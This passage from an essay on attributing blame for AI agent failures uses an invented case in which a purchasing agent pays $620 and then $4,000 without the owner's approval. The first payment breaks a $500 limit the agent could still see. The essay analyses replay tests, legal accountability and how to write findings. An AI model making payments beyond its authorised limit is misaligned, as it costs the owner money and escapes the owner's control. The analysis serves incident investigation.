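The re-runs seem to have helped. When the researchers skipped them and relied on the scoring model's scores, they had 4,126 training pairs instead of 671, but accuracy was lower, at 43.6%. However, the method has no control in which the agent repeats its original action, so at some "critical" steps a second attempt might have succeeded even with the same action. A few wrong labels among hundreds may do little harm in training, but a wrong label would matter much more when deciding whom to blame for a single run.

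For the purchasing agent, a training pair could start from the text it had on day 6, with asking the owner as the better action and paying as the worse one. The agent no longer had the spending limit by then, but asking before sending $4,000 in response to an urgent demand is a good habit even without one. The day 3 payment may be an even clearer example, since the agent could still see the limit. Training can also favour summaries that keep spending limits if the same model writes them, though it can't change the owner's remark.

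### Accountability

In law, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. For example, an employer may be liable for harm an employee caused. Modern law also assigns responsibility only to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states, so an inquiry into accountability can't end with the agent.

Recent work disagrees about who should be responsible for an agent's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies, leaves open whether it should be the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that courts haven't yet settled whether an agent's purchase counts as the product's behaviour, for which the vendor would be liable, or as the user's decision. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility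 for choosing to use the whole chain of services, but holds the provider responsible for serious bugs.

According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators favour holding the deployer responsible, but practitioners say that deployers can struggle to oversee every agent and decision. *LAAF* (2026) divides the work among model providers, developers who build tools and prompts around the model, deployers, and those who oversee it. None of them sees the whole system, so it is unfair to assume that the deployer could have foreseen everything the agent did.

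*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a court would probably treat an agent as the deployer's instrument, so that an order the agent places within its scope binds the deployer. On that view, the owner might have to pay a genuine $4,000 bill and then try to recover the money from the developer. Whether the supplier may keep the payment is a separate question from who should finally bear the loss.

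How responsibility divides between the owner and the developer depends on what each could have known. The owner saw the agent break the spending limit on day 3 and thanked it, so the owner could have foreseen another unapproved purchase and might have prevented it by correcting the agent. But the owner had no obvious reason to expect the software to delete the limit the next day. The developer knew that the software summarised old text, and could have tested whether spending limits survived in the summaries.

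On these facts, the developer seems more responsible for the $4,000, and the owner bears some responsibility for letting the first breach pass. If the manual had clearly told owners to save spending limits in a permanent file, the owner would be more responsible.

### The earliest error or the last chance

Many benchmarks blame the earliest decisive error, with good reason. Later work may build on that error, so correcting it early can prevent wasted effort and other harm as well as the final failure. Blaming the earliest error also leads the investigator to the source of a wrong idea. But an early step may have looked reasonable at the time. On day 2 of the invented case, few people would have seen that $4,000 could depend on asking what counted as a "little thing".

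The argument for assigning responsibility to the last point at which someone could still avoid the outcome is that much more is known by then. On day 6 the amount, the payee and the urgency were visible, and a check then would stop a bad payment whatever had led to it. But this approach tends to pick the final act, as the point-of-commitment rule can, and it may excuse everyone who made that act likely. It is also unfair if the last person or agent to act lacked the necessary information.

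Dray discusses an example from Hart and Honoré in which a mechanic negligently leaves a fault in a plane, the pilot fails to use a procedure that would have corrected it, and the plane crashes. If the pilot knew the procedure and had time to use it, there is a strong case for attributing the crash to the pilot. An airline that wants to prevent another crash should still improve both its maintenance and its pilot training. For an agent run, it is usually best to report the earliest error and the last chance to prevent the failure separately, and to say whether anyone could have recognised each at the time.

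### Innocent messages and susceptible agents

A message can be a turning point without anyone being at fault. Carr mentions that Trotsky caught a fever while shooting ducks in the autumn of 1923, which kept him out of action at a critical point in his quarrel with Stalin. If the fever changed the outcome of the quarrel, the shooting trip was a turning point, but Trotsky could hardly have foreseen that. A customer's harmless question could lead an agent to open the wrong file and fail its task. A report on the run should name the question as a turning point and say that the customer did nothing wrong.

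The agent's susceptibility may matter more than the message. Carr quotes Montesquieu's view that if losing one battle ruins a state, some general cause must have made the state that fragile. Carr rejects the conclusion that accidents never change the course of events, but Montesquieu's point is useful for deciding what to fix, because a susceptible agent will probably meet another trigger soon.

Investigators can test this by keeping the agent's state fixed and varying the message. For example, they could replace the supplier's demand with twenty other ordinary demands. If the agent still pays without asking nearly as often, the susceptibility matters more for repair. If it pays only after one carefully worded message, the wording deserves more attention. In the invented re-runs, the missing limit accounted for most of the susceptibility.

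Someone who exploits an agent's weakness, such as a fraudster, is still responsible even if the agent was easy to fool. Similarly, the law attributes an injury to the person who struck the blow even when the victim had an unusually thin skull. The developer may share responsibility if urgent demands are common and the weakness was easy to find.

### What a written finding should state

Few published explanations of agent failures are based on re-running the agent from partway through a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on such failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working agent mid-run and continued from there, and the other found three.

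A finding about one run should give enough detail for someone else to challenge it. This is how one might look for the invented case:

| Part of the finding | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent paid more than $500 within a day of the supplier's demand without first asking the owner. |
| Contrast | It paid rather than asking. |
| Change tested | One sentence stating the $500 limit, added to the original day 4 summary. The control had a harmless sentence of the same length. |
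| Replay evidence | 100 re-runs of each version from just after the compaction, with the demand sent every time. Without edits, 90 of 100 re-runs from the snapshot and 88 of 100 from the re-executed log ended in payment. The difference was 2 points, ± 9, within the 15-point limit set beforehand. |
| Size and margin | Payments fell from 90% with the control to 10% with the limit, a drop of 80 points, ± 8. In a separate test, 78 of 100 new summaries kept the limit, so its loss was contingent. |
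| Rivals rejected | The seller claimed that the agent would have paid even with the limit in its summary, but it usually asked. The $620 payment and the thanks remain a joint cause, because losing the limit led to payment only 35% of the time without them. |
| Purpose | Repair: the developer should change how the product summarises spending limits. |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend checking that the replay test can detect a fault. In their experiment, they changed one field of a snapshot at a time, and the check caught all 45 changes. The check could not detect anything that the snapshot had failed to save.

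If the purpose is accountability, the finding also needs evidence of what the owner and the developer knew and when. Re-runs can't supply that, so the investigator would have to look at the manual, the developer's test results, earlier complaints, and any warnings the owner saw before day 6.
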